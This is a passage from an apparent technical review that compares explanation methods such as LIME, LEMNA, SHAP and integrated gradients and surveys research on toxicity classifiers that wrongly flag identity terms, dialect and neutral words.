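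They first compared each surrogate's estimate for the original input with the classifier's output. The table gives the root mean square error, where lower is better.

| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 |

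The gap is large, but the measure is weak evidence about attributions because it checks each explanation only at the original input. Kernel SHAP has to match the classifier exactly at that point, so its error would be zero even if it credited the wrong features. With six components and 135 features, LEMNA also has 822 parameters to fit 500 scores, although the count is lower when a PDF lacks some of the features.

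The settings of S also show where the gains came from. For PDF files, Guo and colleagues set S to 10,000 because the order of the features means little. The 134 differences between neighbouring coefficients would have to average about 75 to reach that limit, which is implausible for a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. The fused lasso was effectively switched off, so any improvement on PDFs came from the mixture. For function starts, they set S to 0.0001. Taken literally, no two coefficients in a component could then differ by more than 0.0001, so the 200 bytes were ranked by tiny differences.

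More informative are three tests of the features themselves. For each input, Guo and colleagues took the features that the explanation ranked highest and measured how often the classifier still gave, or newly gave, the input's original label:

- In the deduction test, they blanked those features in the original input. Blanking the top five of up to 200 bytes left at most 25% of function-start cases with their original label.
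- In the augmentation test, they copied the features into a random input of the opposite class. For PDFs, five features were enough to flip 75% of cases.
- In the synthetic test, they kept the features and filled the rest of the input with random values. With five features, 85–90% of these inputs received the original label.

LEMNA beat LIME and a random choice of features in all three tests, and on PDFs LIME did no better than chance. The tests support LEMNA's ranking of features, even where the coefficients were nearly equal. They provide less evidence about the size of an attribution, which matters when a comment scores just above a threshold.

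Guo and colleagues also report that the results barely depend on the settings. In their tabulated runs, raising S from 0.0001 to 0.001 changed the deduction result from 5.79% to 5.83% with 25 features blanked. But both values force the coefficients to be almost equal, so this comparison doesn't test the intermediate values a user would probably want for comments.

### Repairing a classifier with its explanations

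LEMNA was also meant to help developers correct errors. In one case, the classifier missed the start of a function because the bytes "50 fd", which almost always occur in the middle of a function, appeared shortly before it. For each error, Guo and colleagues made new training examples by replacing the five most misleading features with random values and keeping the correct label. They then retrained the classifiers.

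| Classifier | Missed, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| function starts, O0 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| function starts, O1 | 48 → 23 | 33 → 29 |
| function starts, O2 | 107 → 59 | 129 → 62 |
| function starts, O3 | 83 → 15 | 41 → 39 |
| PDF malware | 28 → 10 | 13 → 5 |

Errors fell for all five classifiers, though false alarms hardly changed for two of them. However, in the procedure as described, the new training examples came from errors on the test data, and errors were counted on the same data after retraining. The result shows that the method can repair known errors, but not that the classifiers would make fewer errors on new files. There is also no comparison with retraining on features chosen by LIME or at random, so it is unclear how much LEMNA's explanations helped.

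A moderation team could try the same procedure on "Nobody got killed". If an explanation attributed a false alarm to "killed", the team could replace the word and add the new versions to the training data, labeled harmless. Random replacement is riskier here than in code, because a random word might make the comment abusive and the label wrong. A person would have to check the new comments or choose the replacements.

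### Six criteria for comparing explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared LEMNA with two black-box methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and three white-box methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score back through the network so that the total stays the same at every layer.

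They applied the methods to four security systems. Drebin+ detects malicious Android apps from features such as requested permissions, and DAMD does so from the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ reimplements the PDF classifier that Guo and colleagues used. VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code, each cut or padded to 50 tokens. It is the closest of the four to a toxicity classifier, since its input is a short sequence of word-like units.

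The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, so Warnecke and colleagues needed a way to choose between them. They defined six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is the score that remains for the original class after removing the k features with the highest attributions. If the attributions are good, the score falls quickly as k grows.
- Sparsity is high if most attributions are close to zero. After scaling the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, Warnecke and colleagues compute the fraction that falls between −r and r, for every r from 0 to 1.
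- Completeness requires a usable explanation for every possible input. A list of zeros does not count as one.
- Stability is the overlap between the top k features in repeated runs on the same input, |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k, where Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the sets from runs i and j.
- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives without holding up the analyst.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction with a small change to the input.

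They summarised each accuracy and sparsity curve by the area under it. In the table below, lower is better for accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability. All columns except the second are averages over the four systems.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on VulDeePecker | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.772 | 0.318 | 0.21 |
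| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.306 | 175 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.757 | 0.314 | 14.7 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.574 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.625 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.069 |

LIME was more accurate than LEMNA on all four systems, including the PDF classifier (0.257 against 0.405), where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, used three components instead of six, and trained a different network. They also ran LIME with a different penalty from the ridge penalty in its text version. Guo and colleagues had found that four components did about as well as six on function starts, so the number of components probably doesn't fully explain the different results. LEMNA's advantage disappeared in a different implementation, which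 is a good reason not to assume it for comments.

LIME matched integrated gradients on VulDeePecker without access to the network. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that LIME benefits from removing whole tokens, whereas the white-box methods compute an attribution for each of the 200 numbers that represent a token and then add them up. Toxicity classifiers represent words in a similar way, so the general superiority of white-box methods may not extend to them.

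### Why LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions

The drawback of grouping was clear in one malicious Android app from the GoldDream family, which intercepts text messages and phone calls and sends the records to an outside server. Warnecke and colleagues scaled the attributions for the app's instructions and counted those above 0.2. This left 14 instructions to inspect with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA.

They attribute LEMNA's dense explanations on VulDeePecker to the fused lasso, and the same reasoning fits this app. They set S to 0.001 for both systems. If thousands of coefficients lie within 0.001 of each other and the largest is scaled to 1, most of the others can end up close to 1. A comment is much shorter, but a small S would still make the tool highlight most of it, so a moderator would learn little about which words to look at.

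Sparsity should not be the only goal, though. A method that highlighted one arbitrary word in each comment would be sparse but useless, and an explanation of an insult spread over five words needs to include all five.

### Unstable and empty explanations

None of the black-box methods reached a stability of 0.5 on any system. On VulDeePecker, two runs of LIME shared about 41% of their top ten tokens, and two runs of LEMNA about 40%. Two random choices of ten tokens from 50 would share 20% on average. Warnecke's doctoral thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), gives somewhat different averages, 0.353 for LIME and 0.289 for LEMNA, but the conclusion is the same.

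These runs used 500 copies, a tenth of LIME's default for text, and some of the inputs had hundreds of thousands of features. Instability should be a smaller problem for a 20-word comment with 5,000 copies. This is easy to check by running the explanation several times and seeing whether the same words rank highest.

Empty explanations have a different cause. Black-box methods need the classifier to assign some of the altered copies to the other class. Removing features from a malicious app soon makes it look benign, but removing features from a benign app almost never makes it look malicious. For one harmless app, Kernel SHAP returned only zeros. Warnecke found that, on average across the four systems, 33% of inputs had fewer than 5% of their copies change class, ranging from 7% of inputs for VulDeePecker to 66% for Drebin+.

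Toxicity classifiers probably have the same imbalance, since deleting words from a polite comment seldom turns it into abuse. This is a minor obstacle to explaining false alarms, where the score is high and deletions can lower it, but a more serious one to explaining why the classifier missed abuse. If the comment and every shortened copy score 0.05, all the attributions will be close to zero, and the developer will not find out which insult the classifier failed to recognise.

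LEMNA's average run time of 175 seconds comes almost entirely from DAMD, where it took 686 seconds per app. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA took 6 seconds and LIME took 0.03. These times exclude making and scoring the copies. With a web service like Perspective, waiting for the scores would take most of the time, so choosing between LIME and LEMNA would make little difference to the total.

Warnecke and colleagues based their robustness ratings on attacks that other researchers had published. They found successful attacks on every method except LEMNA, which they left unrated because the attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP had not covered it.

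### Which method to use without access to the model

Warnecke and colleagues recommend a white-box method, either integrated gradients or LRP, for anyone who can inspect the network's internals, and LIME for anyone who can't. By that advice, outsiders who study Perspective should use LIME, and a team that runs an open classifier such as Detoxify can use a white-box method.

An auditor of a closed classifier can also train a copy on the original's predictions and explain the copy with a white-box method. Warnecke tried this with Drebin+ and Mimicus+, using copies with one, two or three layers. LRP explanations of the copies and the original shared about 70% of their top ten features on Drebin+ and about 55% on Mimicus+. He concludes that the copies' explanations were better than those from black-box methods but still deviated from the original's. For toxicity the deviation could be serious,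 because a copy may match most of the original's scores and still treat a rare word differently. An auditor would have to confirm any suspicious word by submitting edited comments to the original classifier.

The comparison also showed that features with no connection to security contributed strongly to the predictions of all four classifiers. VulDeePecker responded to semicolons and brackets, and Mimicus+ to the number of boxes in US letter size in a document. All four classifiers were at least 90% accurate on their test data, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem. A toxicity classifier has the same kind of fault when harmless words raise its score.

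### Later work, and the missing test on comments

Newer security research still uses the same criteria but has moved away from LEMNA's design. According to *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of explanations for intrusion detection on connected devices, an earlier framework called E-XAI applied the same six criteria to three network-intrusion datasets. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) proposes XSEC, a classifier that produces its own explanations. In that paper's tests, LEMNA's explanations were sometimes sparser than XSEC's but generally less faithful. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and LEMNA were all less stable than XSEC's because these methods depend on randomly altered copies of the input. XSEC cannot explain an existing toxicity classifier, since it would have to replace that classifier.

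*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also responds to the objection to straight-line surrogates. It introduces HF-LIME, a general-purpose method whose surrogate is made of linear pieces joined together. Its approximation error was on average 32% lower than that of the methods it was compared with. The benefit for comments is uncertain because a word is either present or absent, so its effect has no curve for the pieces to fit. The surrogate would improve on LIME only if it included terms for combinations of words.

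LEMNA has therefore not been tested on toxicity classifiers. A fair test would run it on the same comments and classifier as LIME, with a range of values for S, and would separate comments with a single abusive word from comments where the abuse lies in a phrase. The fused lasso should make explanations worse for the first group and might improve them for the second.

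## Why do classifiers score identity terms and neutral words as toxic?

A toxicity classifier learns which words predict the labels in its training data. Unless those data include enough harmless comments containing a given word, the classifier cannot distinguish a word that makes a comment abusive from one that merely appears in abusive comments. People attack some groups online far more than others, so the classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. It can also learn to associate topic words, hashtags and features of dialect with toxicity, depending on where the comments came from and who rated them. Some recent language models rarely mislabel harmless uses of these words in simple test sentences, but a 2024 audit found that commercial moderation services still made many such mistakes.

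### How a group's name becomes evidence

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem in a Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The table shows how often some identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column is an estimate that assumes 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data.

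| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share of comments with the term (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The estimate comes from Bayes' rule:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) · P(toxic) / P(word)

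For "gay" this gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 0.58, so a classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would be right more often than not. Jigsaw's network could in principle have used the surrounding words to distinguish insults from self-descriptions. But by the same arithmetic, only about 270 of the 127,820 comments used "gay" harmlessly, so learning the difference would have done little to reduce the network's training error.

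Dixon and colleagues call this fault unintended bias and distinguish it from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose harmless comments. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish acceptable ones as they go, the same people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

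### Adding harmless text

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected terms harmlessly. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. For a control version, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. Half of the sentences were toxic. One harmless template was "… people are just like everyone else".

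They summarised the results with the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags as toxic. FPRₜ is the same rate for sentences that contain term t. If the overall rate is 5% and three terms have rates of 20%, 6% and 4%, the FPED is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.17.

The balanced passages reduced the FPED from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the disparity remained. The corresponding figure for missed toxicity also fell from 36.73 to 30.73, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The random passages raised the FPED to 77.72. With about 50 terms, one classifier's FPED cannot exceed 50, so these figures are probably sums over all ten training runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the balanced passages were added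 and 11 points after.

The FPED is an awkward measure because it depends on the threshold, grows with the number of terms and doesn't show which terms have the problem. It also equals zero if the classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless sentences for every term.

### Three measures that need no threshold

Borkan and colleagues proposed measures based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For each group, they separate the comments that mention it (the subgroup) from all the others (the background) and compute three AUCs:

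- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell abuse of the group from ordinary talk about it.
- Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to missed abuse.

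Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these invented scores:

| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| Mentions the group | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.50 |

Both toxic comments about the group score higher than all the harmless comments, so the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are 1. The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because a harmless comment about the group scores 0.75 and a toxic background comment scores 0.70, which puts one of the four pairs in the wrong order. Any threshold low enough to catch that toxic comment will also flag the harmless one.

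Perspective's first version had an extreme form of this fault. On template sentences, its BPSN AUC was 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more often than not. For "gay" it was 0.57. Jigsaw trained the sixth version with extra harmless text, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed, and the values rose to 0.91 and 0.84. The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for both words in both versions, so testing only sentences with these words would not have revealed the fault.

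The improvement was smaller on real comments. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so the imbalance is not limited to Wikipedia. On this dataset, the sixth version improved mainly on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text. It did not improve on short comments about Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about these groups.

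Word counts do not explain every high score. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, yet Perspective's first version scored harmless sentences with "bisexual" as more toxic than harmless background sentences in about 85% of pairs. One possible reason is that neural networks represent words that appear in similar contexts with similar numbers, so a model that learns to associate "gay" with toxicity may also raise its scores for "bisexual". This explanation is tentative because Perspective's training data may have differed from the data that Dixon and colleagues counted.

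### Topic words, hashtags and names

Words that name no group can become cues through the same kind of imbalance, which in their case often comes from how researchers collected the data. Hate speech is rare in random samples of posts, so researchers search for it. For one widely used collection, they searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Crowd-workers judged 83% of its 24,783 tweets to be hateful or offensive, according to figures in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary word that often appears with the search terms will have few harmless uses in such a collection.

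The choice of authors also matters. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that a single author wrote most of the racist tweets in another well-known dataset. A classifier can do well on that dataset by recognising the author's habits, such as a favourite hashtag or the name of someone the author often argued with. It would then give higher scores to other people's tweets that used the same hashtag. Testing on held-out tweets from the same dataset would not expose this fault, because the same author wrote many of those too.

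There is less evidence on how many false positives such words cause in ordinary comments. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on 20,000 Civil Comments, and it wrongly flagged 118 of 3,684 harmless test comments as toxic. This is a rate of only 3.2%, but because toxic comments are rare, 38% of the comments it flagged were harmless. They describe the false positives as strongly worded political or emotional comments, but their example is a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses", which some readers would call toxic.

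### African American English

A classifier can also penalise a dialect. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" is as harmless as "I saw him yesterday", but Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

They used a statistical model to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the collection of 24,783 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another collection of about 100,000. They then trained a classifier on each collection.

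| Training data | False positive label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Estimating dialect from words is error-prone, but Sap and colleagues also found a disparity in tweets from people who had reported their own race. The classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found evidence of systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined.

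### Biased labels and biased models

A label is biased if raters call a harmless comment toxic because of who wrote it or whom it mentions, while a model is biased if it makes that mistake even where the label is right. Even if raters had judged every Wikipedia comment correctly, the classifier would still have learned to associate "gay" with toxicity because of the imbalance in the data.

The toxicity labels on tweets in African American English are themselves in doubt. Sap and colleagues asked crowd-workers to rate 1,351 tweets again. Some saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and others were prompted to think about the author's likely race. Of those who saw only the tweet, 42.5% said a tweet in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% of those told the dialect and 30.1% of those prompted about race. The tweets were the same, so some of the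 "offensive" ratings depended on what the raters knew about the author. Workers may also have answered more leniently to avoid appearing prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white, so the size of the effect may not hold for other raters.

The distinction matters when interpreting a false positive rate, which is calculated as if the labels were correct. A classifier that reproduces mistaken labels perfectly has a false positive rate of zero. The 46.3% in the table refers to tweets that the raters had marked as not offensive but the classifier flagged anyway. These errors are therefore not copies of the raters' mistakes on the same tweets, although the classifier may have learned to make them from mistaken labels on similar tweets.

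Adding harmless examples can correct an imbalance in the training data, but correcting the labels requires better instructions or different raters. Jigsaw reports in a summary of its own research that raters' identities significantly affect how they rate comments about identity, so the choice of raters partly determines what the classifier scores as toxic.

### HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test sentences whose labels hardly anyone would dispute. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept only those for which at least four agreed with the intended label. The final suite has 3,728 sentences in 29 tests, of which 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless sentences with similar wording.

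The table shows how often three classifiers wrongly flagged harmless sentences. The first is BERT, an early transformer, trained on the collection of 24,783 tweets. The second is Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. The third is Llama-3, whose figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech.

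| Harmless test | Example | BERT | Perspective | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two immigrants." | 79% | 16% | 8% |
| Positive mention of a group | "I love immigrants." | 78% | 46% | 15% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 87% | 96% | 37% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 73% | 84% | 94% |
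| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 71% | 82% | 80% |
| Reclaimed slurs | a slur that members of a group use for themselves | 61% | 72% | 71% |

Llama-3 did far better than BERT on plain mentions of a group, but no better on counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. Counter-speech is harder because the sentence contains hateful wording, and the classifier has to detect that the rest of the sentence condemns it.

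A classifier can achieve a low false positive rate by flagging almost nothing. SiftNinja, another commercial service that Röttger and colleagues tested, made no mistakes on neutral or positive mentions but detected only 9% of the hateful sentences. A classifier can also treat groups equally and still flag many harmless sentences. Perspective flagged 52% of all the harmless sentences, but it was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups in the suite, so a comparison between groups would probably have shown little wrong.

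HateCheck tests for hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. It labels "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because artists are not a protected group, but a toxicity classifier should still give the sentence a high score. Passing one of HateCheck's tests shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness. The results for reclaimed slurs apply only to English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten other languages but omits those tests because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

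Comparisons between groups can be misleading because the suite does not contain the same harmless sentences for each group. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) lists 178 harmless cases about gay people but only 106 about immigrants. The suite includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so a classifier that wrongly flags them will appear biased against those groups even if it treats plain mentions of all groups equally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) compared only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, and the differences in false positives largely disappeared.

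### How current services and models perform

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used the datasets Civil Comments, HateXplain, SBIC (mostly implicit bias) and ToxiGen (largely machine-written statements about minority groups). The table gives the false positive rates.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
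|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |

The lowest false positive rates are less impressive than they look. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen texts, but it missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. Its 3.3% rate on Civil Comments may be artificially low because Jigsaw produced the labels for that dataset and may have used it in training. The high rates on HateXplain may be partly due to that dataset's doubtful labels.

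Google's service most clearly over-flagged texts about identity groups. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across the services, Hartmann and colleagues found over-flagging of counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. The services may have changed since 2024.

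Language models do much better on HateCheck. Wang and Song tested four in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Even the weakest of the four can have flagged at most 9.4% of the harmless sentences, so it can't have failed on counter-speech as often as Llama-3 did. However, HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training, and real comments are longer and messier.

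An identity term also made two of these models less likely to classify a statement as hateful. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. One statement that Hy4 Preview missed was "Women are just so sickening."

To save money, a platform might train a smaller classifier on a language model's outputs, which is called distillation. Jigsaw warns in a research summary that such classifiers often perform worse in hidden ways, especially on identity-based bias.

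## Do local explanations reveal reliance on identity terms and neutral words?

Some local explanations reveal reliance on identity terms. In the first large quantitative test, occlusion and the size of a model's gradients identified many of the predictions that would change if the comment named a different group. Kernel SHAP did poorly in that test, which did not include LIME. There is less evidence on neutral words, and it comes mostly from individual comments. Developers can train a classifier to give identity terms low attributions. This makes its scores depend less on which group a comment names, but it does not always make error rates more equal.

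### A hashtag that looked toxic

Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, used GPT-2, an early language model, as a toxicity classifier without training it on labelled posts. They instructed it to write something toxic and measured how probable the post was as a continuation, then repeated this with the opposite instruction. If the first probability was higher, they classified the post as toxic. To see which words influenced the results, they applied LIME to twelve posts, eight of which the model had misclassified.

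Two of the errors were harmless posts with no offensive words. One was an automated security notice that began with "#HackAlert" and reported a failed login, and LIME highlighted the hashtag and "password". The other was a remark about waiting for someone you love, and LIME highlighted "There". Wang and Chang conclude that the model treated the hashtag and some harmless words as signs of toxicity. They suspect these words had occurred near toxic material in GPT-2's training text, but they did not test this.

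Other explanations were less surprising. For example, LIME highlighted "raping" in a news report about a man charged with rape and murder.

The hashtag is worth following up, but it is weak evidence of a systematic fault because this classifier was barely better than guessing. Its macro-F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed toxicity, was between 0.57 and 0.60 on three datasets, where random guessing scored about 0.50. Such a classifier makes many errors with no consistent cause, and LIME ranks the words of a comment whether or not the error has a consistent cause. One could add "#HackAlert" to several dozen other harmless posts and see whether their scores rise.

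This classifier would also have allowed an unusual check on LIME. In its basic form, its score p splits exactly into one term per word:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σₜ [ log P(wₜ | toxic instruction, earlier words) − log P(wₜ | opposite instruction, earlier words) ]

If "#HackAlert" really raised the score, its own term or those of the words after it should be large.

Individual cases can also mislead because different methods can explain the same classifier differently. Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and integrated gradients to high-confidence predictions from their Civil Comments classifier. SHAP concentrated attribution on a few words, while integrated gradients spread it widely. In one comment that the classifier rated 99.7% likely to be harmless, integrated gradients gave the highest attributions to "away", "war" and "to". This example alone doesn't show whether the classifier relied on "to"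 or the method gave attribution to a word that had no effect.

### When an identity term gets a high attribution

An explanation that highlights an identity term can be checked by swapping that term for another group's. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small neural network on Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to "gay", which is consistent with the lower score when "straight" replaces it.

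They also averaged the attributions over a whole test set, which reveals more about the classifier than the attributions for a single sentence. The average was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual" and 0.012 for "lesbian", compared with −0.002 across the vocabulary.

A high attribution for an identity term can be appropriate. Hate speech targets a group, so a hate speech classifier should respond to the group's name in a sentence that says its members deserve to die. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) therefore separates two properties. A term is necessary if the prediction tends to change when the term changes, and sufficient if the prediction tends to stay the same when everything else changes. The paper treats high sufficiency as a sign that the classifier is over-sensitive to the term. It also predicts that identity terms will be less necessary for classifiers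 trained on general abuse, as most toxicity classifiers are, than for those trained on hate speech, because abuse can target a person without mentioning a group.

There is a further complication, because occlusion measures a deletion effect and a swap measures a substitution effect. Suppose occlusion masks the word "Muslim" in "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread", which gives the deletion effect D(Muslim). Putting "Christian" in the same place gives a second deletion effect, measured against the same masked comment. The effect of swapping one for the other is then

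S = D(Muslim) − D(Christian)

The table shows three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Masked | "Muslim" | "Christian" | Deletion effect of "Muslim" | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Occlusion would correctly reveal the problem in A. It would also give "Muslim" a high attribution in B, where it is more informative than the swap because B wrongly raises the toxicity score equally for both religions. It would not reveal the problem in C, where "Muslim" has almost no effect but "Christian" lowers the score a lot. Whether attributions predict the effects of swaps therefore depends on which of these patterns real classifiers follow.

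### Testing sixteen explanation variants against group swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using thousands of comments from Civil Comments and a dataset from a 2019 Jigsaw competition on unintended bias. The competition's comments came from the same archive as Civil Comments, so the second dataset is not a fully independent check. They kept comments that mentioned a single group by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and left out those with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason for a high score.

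They tested five models. BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, were trained on labelled comments. The other three, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were language models that received a definition of toxicity and answered yes or no.

For each comment, Wang and colleagues replaced the identity terms with those of every other group and computed the individual unfairness:

IU = | f(comment) − average of f(comment with another group) |

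Here f is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original comment. If a comment about Muslims has a toxicity score of 0.80, and the Christian and Jewish versions score 0.50 and 0.70, for an average of 0.60, the unfairness is |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Opposite changes can cancel out. If the other two versions scored 0.70 and 0.90, the unfairness would be zero.

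They then explained the original comment using 16 variants of common methods, including occlusion, Kernel SHAP, attention weights, and several gradient-based methods. From each explanation they took the identity term's attribution or, if there were several identity terms, the attribution with the largest absolute value. They calculated the correlation between this attribution and the individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values of these correlations to get what they call the fairness correlation.

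A high fairness correlation means that the identity term gets large attributions in the comments where swapping the group would change the prediction most. The explanation method doesn't use the swapped versions, so the correlation tests whether attributions predict the effect of a substitution.

### Which methods found the unfair predictions

The table shows the results for race on Civil Comments. The last column is comprehensiveness, a common measure of faithfulness. It is higher when masking the words with the highest attributions lowers the predicted class's score more.

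| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
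| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and gradient methods with an L2 norm did best on Qwen3-4B. The pattern was similar for gender and religion and for the other models. But the correlations for Qwen3-4B were low. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variation in unfairness, so these attributions are at best a rough guide to which comments a language model treats unfairly.

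Gradient methods compute an attribution for each coordinate of a word's numerical representation, and the L2 and mean versions combine these attributions differently. The mean version averages them, so attributions of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel to zero. The L2 version takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.42 for the same pair. It shows how strongly the model responds to the word but not in which direction.

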